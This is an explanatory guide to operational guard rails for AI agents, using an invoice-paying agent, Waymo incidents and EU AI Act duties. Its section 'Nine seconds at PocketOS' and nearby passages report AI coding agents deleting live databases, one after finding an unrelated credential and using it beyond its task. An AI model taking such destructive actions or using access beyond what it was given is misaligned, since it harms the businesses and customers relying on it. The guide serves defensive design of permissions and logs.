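# Operational guard rails for AI systems: scope, logs, override, operator training, liability and signalling

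## What are the six requirements, and when do they matter?

Operational guard rails are the limits, records and procedures that keep an AI system under human direction while an organisation is using it. They are separate from the training that developers give a model before release, because they have to work even when the model gets something wrong. Much of the current interest in them comes from the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending payments, instead of only answering. A person can read a chatbot's wrong answer and discard it, but when an agent sends a wrong payment, the money has left the account before anyone reviews it.

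Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work. A company that builds a system for its own use is both under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The overseer is a person the deployer assigns to watch the system and step in when necessary.

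Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and sends the payment. A clerk in the accounts department handles the invoices that the agent refers to a person. The software firm that built and sells the agent is the provider, the company is the deployer, and the clerk is the overseer.

### The six requirements

An organisation that wants such a system to stay governable when things go wrong needs the following.

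- A stated operating scope. Provider and deployer write down the tasks, conditions and permissions within which the system may act, what it must never do, and what happens at the boundary; without such a scope statement, staff drift into using the system for work on which nobody has tested it.
- A visible action log. This is a time-ordered record of what the system did, on whose authority and with what result, and it guards against errors that nobody notices or can trace.
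- A fast human override. The overseer can stop the system, reverse its actions or take over, and the system then enters a safe state, such as a payment queue on hold. The failure to prevent is harm that goes on growing while people look for the switch.
- Skill maintenance for overseers. They keep practising the work that the system now does, so that a breakdown does not leave them in charge of a task they have forgotten how to perform.
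- Clear attribution of fault to owners. Provider and deployer settle before deployment who answers for each kind of failure. Otherwise the blame tends to land on the person nearest the controls, whom a Harvard law publication, the JOLT Digest, describes as a "liability sponge".
- A signal when the AI acts alone. Overseers and outsiders can see when no person is checking the system's work, and so do not assume that somebody else has approved it.

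The closest precedent is *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, an undated policy paper from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines. The Society wants users to know an AI system's limits and its current mode. For safety-critical uses it adds a fallback to a safe state, override controls and operator training, and it would make developers liable for how their systems perform. Drawing on some 40 years of automation research, it argues that designers expect people to compensate for a machine's limits, even though people often cannot see where those limits are. Its list includes a duty to share accident data with government agencies but no action log. The insurance consultant Chris Bassett includes an action log in a checklist for AI agents, along with a pre-defined scope, a tested path for overriding a decision,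 and a way to roll back an output and everything that followed from it.

Governments have moved in the same direction. The framework that Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* starts with limits on agents' powers. The law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), also lists contact points for malfunctions, and training to maintain essential human skills. This agreement shows what practitioners worry about, but experiments and accident records are needed to tell whether the measures work.

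### Why ordinary days are a poor test

Stress here means conditions outside the routine of a system or its overseers, such as unusual inputs, failing parts, overload or lack of time. A long period without problems is weak evidence of how they will perform under stress, because it includes few such conditions.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure the difference. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, one of general office-style assistance and one that simulates an airline's customer service desk, and repeated every task five times. They then disturbed the conditions: they reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and altered the format in which data arrived. For each disturbance they computed a robustness score:

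robustness = success rate under disturbance ÷ success rate under normal conditions, capped at 1

An agent that completes 90% of its tasks normally and 45% under disturbance would score 0.5. Nothing in its normal record would reveal this.

In the study, most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Rewording caused more trouble, and much more for some models than for others. Models that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently when it was repeated unchanged. Across model releases in the 24 months to mid-2026, overall reliability improved far less than accuracy. In the customer service tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, although the newest models committed markedly fewer violations overall. The study excluded deliberate attacks and tested only mild disturbances, so the good scores for failing tools do not indicate how models would handle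 a serious outage.

Stress can also overwhelm the arrangements that support a system, even when the system itself is coping fairly well. In December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at one point and darkened traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes social media videos of several Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited too long for a reply. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when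 its service was young, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company published no figures for the number of requests or the length of the delays, so it is hard to judge how close the checks came to keeping up with demand.

The accounts department could have the same problem. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices a day and refers 2% of them to the clerk, who needs ten minutes for each. That is 20 invoices, or a little over three hours of work. One morning several large suppliers change their invoice layout, and the agent, working exactly as designed, refers 30% instead. The clerk now has 300 invoices, or 50 hours of work, to get through in a day, and will either let the queue grow or start approving payments unread.

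### Hard and soft guard rails

Suppose the company wants a person to approve every payment above €10,000. It can write that rule into the agent's instructions. This is a soft guard rail, a limit that exists only as an instruction to the model or to staff. Or it can have its bank reject any such payment from the agent's account that lacks a second signature. This is a hard guard rail, a limit enforced by something outside the AI model, so it holds whatever the model produces.

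Soft guard rails do fail. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Cyber security agencies from five countries give a hypothetical case in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An agent that installs software updates has permission to write anywhere in the file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. This could happen without any instruction failing, because the permissions allowed the deletion and nothing checked who was asking. The agencies conclude that the permissions an organisation gives an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce.

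However, a hard guard rail is only as good as the rule it enforces. A bank that blocks single payments above €10,000 will let through two payments of €6,000 for the same €12,000 invoice, unless the company also caps the total per supplier. Permissions can also become outdated. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at deployment. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert, and the log looks legitimate because every entry carries the trusted agent's identity. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and paying invoices is at best a borderline case.

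The distinction between hard and soft applies beyond spending limits. A log is hard if a separate program writes it and soft if the agent reports on itself. An override is hard if it cuts off the agent's access to the bank and soft if it only sends the agent a message to stop. Training cannot be hard in the same sense, although a company can lock untrained staff out of the approval screen.

### Control and oversight

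Regulators use "control" and "oversight" almost interchangeably, and Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that this lets organisations claim more supervision than they have. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or while the system runs and aim to prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for work that happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and that detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight can help to prevent a failure only if it leads to control. For example, an alarm for unusual payments can help prevent a fraudulent one only if someone can then block it.

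The override and programmed limits on operating scope are both control in this sense. A scope statement that nobody has turned into software or working procedure is only policy, so it counts as oversight. Reviewing the action log is oversight because it looks at what the system has already done. Liability is also oversight, and works mainly through the incentive it gives managers beforehand. Manheim and Homewood treat training as something that makes human control possible, and they list loss of skill among the ways it fails. They do not classify a signal that the AI is acting alone. By their logic, it supports control when it reaches an overseer in time to act, and oversight when a supplier learns from it that no human made the decision and that it may be worth asking for one who will.

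The boundary depends partly on where one draws the edge of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human quality inspector at the end, which one can describe as an automated process that a person oversees or as a single system that includes a person. They accept either description if the organisation records which risk the arrangement addresses and how it could fail. They also count a model's standing instructions as control, even without a hard guard rail, so they would treat an ignored instruction as a control failure.

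When a system is under stress, the requirements differ in when they help. If the agent sends 400 wrong payments in a minute, the log will record them all and the contract may determine who bears the loss, but neither will stop the next payment. Later repair is sometimes good enough. Manheim and Homewood point out that banks can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transaction. Where the harm is fast and permanent, only control helps, and human control helps only if the person can understand the problem and react before the damage is done. Manheim and Homewood add that for some systems no available method of supervision will be sufficient, and that having a person in the process is not evidence that supervision is sufficient.

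### What EU law requires, and from when

The AI Act has an approximate counterpart for five of the six requirements.

| Requirement | Control or oversight | Article of the AI Act | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated operating scope | Control, if enforced | 13 (information for deployers) | High-risk |
| Visible action log | Oversight | 12 (record-keeping) | High-risk |
| Fast human override | Control | 14 (human oversight) | High-risk |
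| Skill maintenance | Makes control possible | 4 (AI literacy) and 26 (deployers' duties) | All for Article 4; high-risk for Article 26 |
| Attribution of fault | Oversight | None | Left to liability law |
| Signal when the AI acts alone | Supports either | 50 (transparency) | Certain systems, whether or not high-risk |

Terminology is inconsistent. Article 14 is headed "Human oversight", but it includes the power to stop a running system, which Manheim and Homewood call control. Article 50 matches the signalling requirement only loosely, because telling people that they are dealing with an AI system does not tell them that no human is checking it.

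Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply with its duty to mark AI-generated content. Article 4 also applies already, in a softened form. Providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a given level. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that an Annex III system already on the market before its start date is exempt from the high-risk duties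 unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

The invoice-paying agent may not fall under the high-risk duties at all. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The examples of high-risk use in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include exam scoring, recruitment software and credit scoring, and paying a supplier resembles none of them. The agent could still count as high-risk if the software firm sells it as a general-purpose agent that could also sort job applications. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, such a system is high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms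 of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the rest of the material shows that those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

The Act does not set rules for deciding fault. Article 1 lists what the regulation covers, from prohibited practices and high-risk requirements to market surveillance and support for innovation, and the list in Osborne Clarke's amended text contains no rules on compensation. A regulator may therefore be able to penalise a provider or deployer for neglecting one of the other duties, but a supplier who has lost money through the agent's mistake still has to use contract, negligence or product liability law to establish who must pay.

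## How can a system's operating scope be made binding?

Engineers of self-driving cars have more practice than most in writing down where a system may operate. Their description, called the operational design domain, is a good starting point for writing an AI agent's scope statement. Their experience also shows that a car can drive out of a carefully written domain.

### The operational design domain

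SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that sets out levels of driving automation, defines the domain as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". Examples include limits on geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides the vocabulary to describe a domain fully. It divides conditions into scenery (road types, junctions, temporary structures such as roadworks), environment (rain, fog, light, data connection) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car's own speed). A simple domain might be the freeways of one named county, at up to 105 km/h, in no more than moderate rain, with no snow and no closed lanes.

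A car can easily check some of these conditions. It can determine the county from a map and its satellite position, and the time of day from a clock. To check for rain, it needs a sensor and a threshold. Closed lanes are much harder, because roadworks change faster than maps are updated, and the car then has to use its AI perception to recognise the closure from cones and signs. It therefore relies on the component most likely to err in unfamiliar surroundings to detect that they are unfamiliar.

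How a car responds at the boundary of its domain depends on its level of automation. At Level 3, the system signals a person in the car to take over. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* places Waymo's cars at Level 4, meaning they drive without human supervision but only in certain places and conditions. A Level 4 car that is about to leave its domain must reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. This is the safe state described in the previous section, and the car must detect the boundary early enough to reach that state.

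### Waymo's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo said the construction zone incident caused no collisions or injuries, and that it stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets on the day of the ban.

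Similar incidents had occurred in the spring, according to the chronology Waymo gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six events in April, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems and had updated the software on all cars capable of driverless operation by 29 June, before the November incidents.

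Waymo attributes the spring incidents to two faults. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Better perception would not fix the second fault, because the software may have detected the cones but put another rule ahead of the rule about the boundary. A different Waymo recall involved a similar gap between detection and response. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company reported that on faster roads a car might detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping.

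Waymo's cars did not treat a closed lane in a construction zone as a boundary, though such a lane is off limits to a taxi whether or not the zone lies within the system's formal operating domain. Waymo's construction zone filing does not state whether these zones are outside that domain or inside it, as a hazard the car should handle, so the incidents could also be classified as ordinary driving errors.

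A much cruder limit did keep the cars out. NHTSA (2026) recorded that Waymo had "modified the scope of vehicle operations to restrict freeway driving" while it was still developing the June software fix. In November the DMV wrote a freeway restriction into the company's deployment permit, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). A car can check on a map whether a road is a freeway, without having to recognise cones. But the restriction also rules out every freeway trip that would have gone well, which is presumably nearly all of them. Waymo filed a further recall on 19 November over closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

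Waymo's overall safety record is compatible with all this. Sataua reports that Waymo counts 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Very few of those miles can have been driven beside a closed freeway lane.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend surrounding AI with simpler "guards" so that safety depends as little as possible on trusting the AI. They concede that this is difficult for cars, because a guard that has to see the road usually needs AI to do it. An agent that pays invoices is easier to guard, because the amount, payee and date are database fields that ordinary software can check.

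### What belongs in a scope statement for an agent

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a provider's basic compliance task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Their entry for finance agents comes close to the running example. A scope statement starts with such an inventory and then excludes much of what it lists.

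The table lists the parts of such a statement, with entries for the invoice-paying agent. The last column shows the nearest item in Article 13 of the AI Act, which lists the information providers of high-risk systems must give deployers.

| Part | Entry for the invoice-paying agent | Nearest item in Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Pay invoices that match a purchase order | Intended purpose |
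| Data | Invoices, purchase orders and the supplier file; no payroll records | Specifications for input data |
| Tools | Accounting software and the bank's payment service | None |
| Spending and rate limits | At most €5,000 a payment and €40,000 a day | None |
| Forbidden actions | Adding a supplier; changing a supplier's bank details | Warnings about risky uses, including foreseeable misuse |
| Exit conditions | Hold the invoice and refer it to the clerk | Human oversight measures |
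| Expiry | Access ends after 90 days unless the finance director renews it | Expected lifetime of the system |

Companies are probably most likely to forget exit conditions and expiry. Exit conditions serve the same purpose for an agent as stopping on the hard shoulder does for a vehicle. Without them, an agent built to complete tasks may look for a way around a refused payment. Expiry guards against outdated permissions like those in the cyber security agencies' procurement scenario.

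Article 3 of the Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A vendor therefore cannot advertise an agent for every use and then narrow its purpose in the small print. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions.

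A scope statement goes further than Article 13. It records the deployer's decisions as well as the provider's, since only the deployer knows which suppliers it trusts and how much it can afford to lose in a day. It also sets limits, whereas a provider can meet Article 13 with a clear warning and no technical barrier. However, Article 9 separately requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible.

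Neither article mentions spending caps or access rights for tools. Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act's cybersecurity requirement still implies such limits, because a system that can call outside tools is secure only if something other than the model restricts its access. This is their reading of the Act, and the technical standard that should settle the details was still a working draft when they wrote in April 2026. The invoice-paying agent is probably not high-risk, so the company would have to obtain the Article 13 information by contract.

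### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the service. The company's founder describes what happened next (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

The agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single delete command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Railway's interface required no confirmation. The volume held both the live customer database and the backups, and all of it was gone in nine seconds.

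When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted one of its rules, which was never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and a deletion request to a hosting company is not a git command, so on a literal reading the rule did not apply. The agent's reply treated the rule as binding, but a model writes such an explanation after the event, so it is poor evidence of what led to the action. On either reading, the rule was text that the model had to interpret.

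The token was the larger problem. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete live data. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab admits that access levels were not obvious when creating a token, but says a suitable narrower token existed. According to Crane's post, Railway offered no such restriction.

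Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists, apart from a separate login scheme for outside applications, apply to one workspace, or to one project and its environment. This restricts where a token works, but apparently not what it can do there. A token for staging alone would have saved the database, but one issued for changing the live service's domains could probably still have deleted the live volume.

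The most recent backup PocketOS could access was three months old. When people arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of them, so Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Crane's post instead gives 30 hours as the time PocketOS had waited for Railway to establish whether recovery was possible. When Crane wrote it, PocketOS's customers were already working from the old backup. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data after about two days, apparently in full.

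Several things should have prevented the deletion or softened it. Each depended on something that the agent could ignore or bypass.

| Safeguard | What it depended on | A hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against destructive commands | The model's reading of its instructions | Railway rejects a deletion until a person confirms it by a route closed to the agent |
| Work in staging only | The description of the task | A credential that works only in staging |
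| Token for domain changes | Crane's intention when creating it | A token that permits domain changes and nothing else |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | Someone using Railway's dashboard | The same delay for every deletion, by whatever route |
| Backups | The survival of the original volume | Copies in a separate account whose credentials the agent cannot reach |

The delay is the most frustrating entry because Railway had already built it. Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions made through the dashboard, but carried out those made through the programming interface immediately. Another customer had apparently lost a volume in the same way on 13 April, and a member of staff explained in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the interface bypassed the delay. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to the interface.

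Crane wanted to go beyond a delay and require a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete. That would be a stronger barrier, but it would also block the ordinary scripts that companies use to delete old test data overnight. A delay lets those scripts run and leaves two days to notice a mistake, so it seems better for most deletions. It would not help with a bank transfer, which someone has to stop before the money is sent.

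Abdelwahab also recommends a connection that Railway built for agents, which has a fixed set of tools. A fixed set of tools is a hard limit only when the agent cannot reach a credential for a different route, and the PocketOS agent caused the damage by finding one. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed tools mean an agent cannot "go rogue" there is therefore too confident.

Using a newer model does not reliably solve the problem either. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after mistaking a live environment for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to a Russian-language report (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*).

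### Permissions for the invoice-paying agent

PocketOS's token violated the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and user gets only the access that the job requires. To apply it to the invoice-paying agent, the company has to turn each line of the scope statement into a setting in a system that the agent does not control.

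It gives the agent its own login at the bank. The bank keeps a list of approved suppliers with their account numbers, and the agent can choose from the list but cannot edit it. The company also lowers the threshold for human approval from the €10,000 of the earlier example to €5,000, and adds a daily total. The bank then applies one test to every payment the agent submits:

pay only if the supplier is on the list, and amount ≤ €5,000, and amount + total already paid today ≤ €40,000

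Failed payments go to the clerk. The agent can read bank details in the company's supplier file but cannot change them. When a supplier moves to a new bank, a member of staff phones the number already on file and a colleague enters the change.

Suppose a fraudster sends a €4,800 invoice in the name of a real supplier, with a note giving a new account number. The invoice looks genuine and quotes a real purchase order, and the agent believes it. Under a soft rule ("be suspicious of changed bank details"), the money might well be lost. Here the agent cannot enter the new number, so if it submits the payment, the money goes to the real supplier, who can be expected to return it or deduct it from the next bill.

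The daily total limits how much the agent can wrongly pay out in a day. At €5,000 each, the 400 wrong payments in the previous section would come to €2 million, but with a daily limit of €40,000 the bank stops after eight, however fast the agent works. This also gives the clerk some time to reach the override. The €40,000 is still lost if the suppliers do not repay it, and the contract between the company and the software firm should settle who bears that loss.

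The bank would still accept a second payment of the same invoice, or split payments like those in the earlier example, because it doesn't see the invoices. The accounting software has to catch these by refusing any payment that would take the total paid above the value of the purchase order. This works only if the agent cannot edit purchase orders.

The company must also prevent the agent from raising its own limits. The agent's login should have no access to the bank's settings, and no one should leave the clerk's or finance director's password in a file on the machine where the agent runs. The PocketOS agent found its token in such a file.

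### Can a general-purpose system have a scope?

One objection is that driving is a single task, while a general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software or answer a tax question. Nobody can list the conditions under which such a model works properly, so it seems to have no natural domain to specify.

As a point about abilities, this is correct. Traditional safety engineering relies on a near-complete understanding of critical components, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for AI. Testing is a weak substitute. If all one knows about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, they put the chance that it will run for the same time again at about one half. A simple model gives this result. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and every rate is equally plausible at the outset, then after *n* hours without failure:

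chance of no failure in the next *m* hours = *n* ÷ (*n* + *m*)

An agent that has made no wrong payments in three months has a 50% chance of making none in the next three. For a 90% chance, it would need 27 months without an error. The provider would probably have replaced the model more than once in that time.

Failure-free operation supports stronger predictions for well-understood components. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are initially 95% confident that a component contains no relevant faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. Engineers could have similar confidence in the bank's payment test, since an auditor can read the whole rule in a minute and try every boundary value.

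The reply to the objection is to limit the agent's permissions, even though nobody can limit its capabilities. The model behind the invoice-paying agent may be capable of negotiating prices or reorganising the accounts, but in this deployment it has no login that would let it do either. The law treats agents similarly. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent's regulatory profile depends on the domain it works in, the external actions it performs and the people whose rights it affects, rather than on its internal architecture.

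This reply is strong for payments but weaker for open-ended tools. Permission to pay up to €5,000 to a listed supplier allows a narrow range of outcomes. Permission to send email allows a polite reminder, but also a leaked price list or a promise that a court might treat as a contract, and permission to run code is broader still. A company can restrict the recipients, or confine the code to a machine with no live data and no internet access, but it cannot write a numerical limit that separates good emails from bad ones. Part of the scope for these tools will therefore remain an instruction to the model, and the company should not treat that part as binding.

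Permissions that each looked reasonable when granted can also be unsafe together. For example, an agent that may read confidential contracts and write to outsiders can leak the contracts. Whoever approves the scope statement therefore has to read it as a whole.

### What narrow permissions cost

Tight limits make an agent less useful, and the company can estimate by how much. If the agent handles 1,000 invoices a day, a daily cap of €40,000 covers them all only if they average about €40 or less. If they average €100, the agent reaches the cap after about 400 payments, and the other 600 wait for a person or for the next day. Paying them all the same day would require a cap of about €100,000, which would make the largest possible daily loss two and a half times as large.

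The limit on single payments adds to the clerk's work. If 30 invoices a day exceed €5,000 and the agent already refers 20 others, the clerk has 50 to check. At ten minutes each, that takes more than eight hours. The company could hire a second clerk, or it could raise the limit to €8,000 and accept larger mistakes. It could also exempt a few long-standing suppliers whose invoices hardly vary. This is probably the cheapest option, but someone has to keep the exemptions up to date.

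Starting with limits that are too tight and widening them later is safer, because a refused payment leaves a record and prompts a complaint, while an excessive permission can go unnoticed until something uses it. Crane found out what the PocketOS token could do only after the agent had used it.

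## What makes an action log usable as evidence?

A refused payment is on record only if a program logs it. For that record to settle a dispute, people who distrust the company, such as auditors or a supplier's lawyers, must be able to rely on it. They did not watch the agent at work, and they will suspect that whoever hands over the file has edited it first.

### What a stranger has to reconstruct

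Suppose a supplier complains in March that it never received €3,200 for an invoice due in October. The company finds that the agent paid the money into an account the supplier does not recognise. The agent cannot change bank details, so either an employee entered the wrong number or someone bypassed the restriction. Someone who wasn't involved can tell which happened only if the log contains something like the following.

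| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the disputed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Time | In what order did things happen? | 14 October 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| System version | What exactly was running? | Agent release, model version, instructions and limits in force |
| Instruction | What was the agent asked to do, and by whom? | Pay matched invoices due this week; schedule set by the accounts manager |
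| Authority | Which permission allowed it? | Payment login, limit €5,000, granted by the finance director on 1 September |
| Action | What command did the agent send? | Pay €3,200 |
| Target | What did the command affect? | Supplier 218, account ending 4471, invoice 90315 |
| Result | What happened? | Bank accepted the payment and returned a reference number |
| Human interventions | Who changed, approved or stopped anything? | Employee 17 changed the account number on 9 October; employee 23 confirmed it |

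The last row shows that two employees changed the account number five days before the payment. The agent paid the account on the list, so the company can stop looking for a fault in the software, but it still has to find out whether a fraudster deceived the employees.

A log entry needs to identify the person or program that requested an action, as well as the login used to carry it out. This record of authority is easy to leave out because the agent's login seems to cover it, but in the cyber security agencies' procurement scenario, the login alone did not reveal the attacker.

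The version field has to record the model's standing instructions and filters as well as its name, because a provider can replace the model, reword the instructions or switch off a filter, and any of these can change what the agent does with the same invoice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators of serious incidents to establish which models took part and which safeguards were active, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements.

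Most logs are probably weakest at recording human interventions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logging concentrates on system events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion over who had delegated what and whether anyone exercised oversight. If the clerk with 300 referred invoices to get through in a day approves them all, a log that only records "approved" 300 times makes this look like diligent checking. If the log also records that each invoice was on screen for four seconds, an investigator can see that the clerk probably barely checked them.

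### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer.

The article lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out which events are relevant. The article does not mention tampering.

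Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, obliges providers to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control. If the invoice-paying agent runs on the software firm's servers, the firm may hold the full log while the company sees a monthly summary. Even if the agent were high-risk, the company could then comply with Article 26(6) while holding almost no evidence of its own.

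Two draft standards are meant to fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the Act. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to such a European standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding articles.

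VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes the international draft as of the end of 2025. The draft calls for log entries during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. When an operation fails, the entry should identify it and include any retries, the fallback and the recovery steps. The draft does not require a fixed format, so two compliant logs could look different. The May 2026 draft of the European standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on storage, log protection and privacy, and on continually reassessing which events to log.

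Neither standard was final in June 2026, when Smith wrote. To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote on delayed drafts that pass their public enquiry, and to leave any comments for the next version. The first edition could therefore contain a technical flaw that a reviewer spotted during the enquiry. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that the first AI Act standard to receive official recognition covers quality management. The EU set fixed start dates for the logging duties that do not depend on the standards, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out.

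### How to make tampering visible

Someone who wants to hide a payment can open an ordinary log file, change a number and save it, and the result looks the same as an unaltered log. Cryptography can make the edit detectable, although it cannot prevent it.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value. For SHA-256, a common choice, the value is 32 bytes long. The same input always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share one. A logging program can use the function to link its entries into a hash chain:

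h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, and h(i) is the value stored beside entry number i. The program starts with a fixed value, h(0). When the first entry arrives, the program hashes it together with h(0) to get h(1). It then hashes the second entry with h(1) to get h(2), and so on. Each value therefore depends on its own entry and every earlier one.

This example uses simple arithmetic in place of the hash function. The calculation starts from 0. For each payment, it multiplies the previous value by 3, adds the amount and keeps the last three digits. The right-hand column shows what happens if someone changes the first payment from €480 to €490.

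| Entry | Original payment | Original value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €480 | 480 | 490 |
| 2 | €125 | 565 | 595 |
| 3 | €960 | 655 | 745 |

The second and third payments are the same as before, but their values have changed. Anyone who recalculates the chain from the altered entries will find that it disagrees with the stored values from entry 1 onwards. (This toy function would be useless in practice, because a forger could easily choose amounts that restore the old values.)

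A forger who controls the whole file can change an entry and then recalculate every stored value. An ordinary computer can do this for a million entries within seconds, and the new chain will be consistent. The company therefore has to keep the newest value somewhere the forger cannot reach. For example, the logging program could send it to an outside auditor every hour, together with the number of entries so far. If someone later rewrites an entry from October, the recalculated chain will no longer match the values the auditor holds. The auditor can also use the entry count to detect whether someone has cut off the end of the log.

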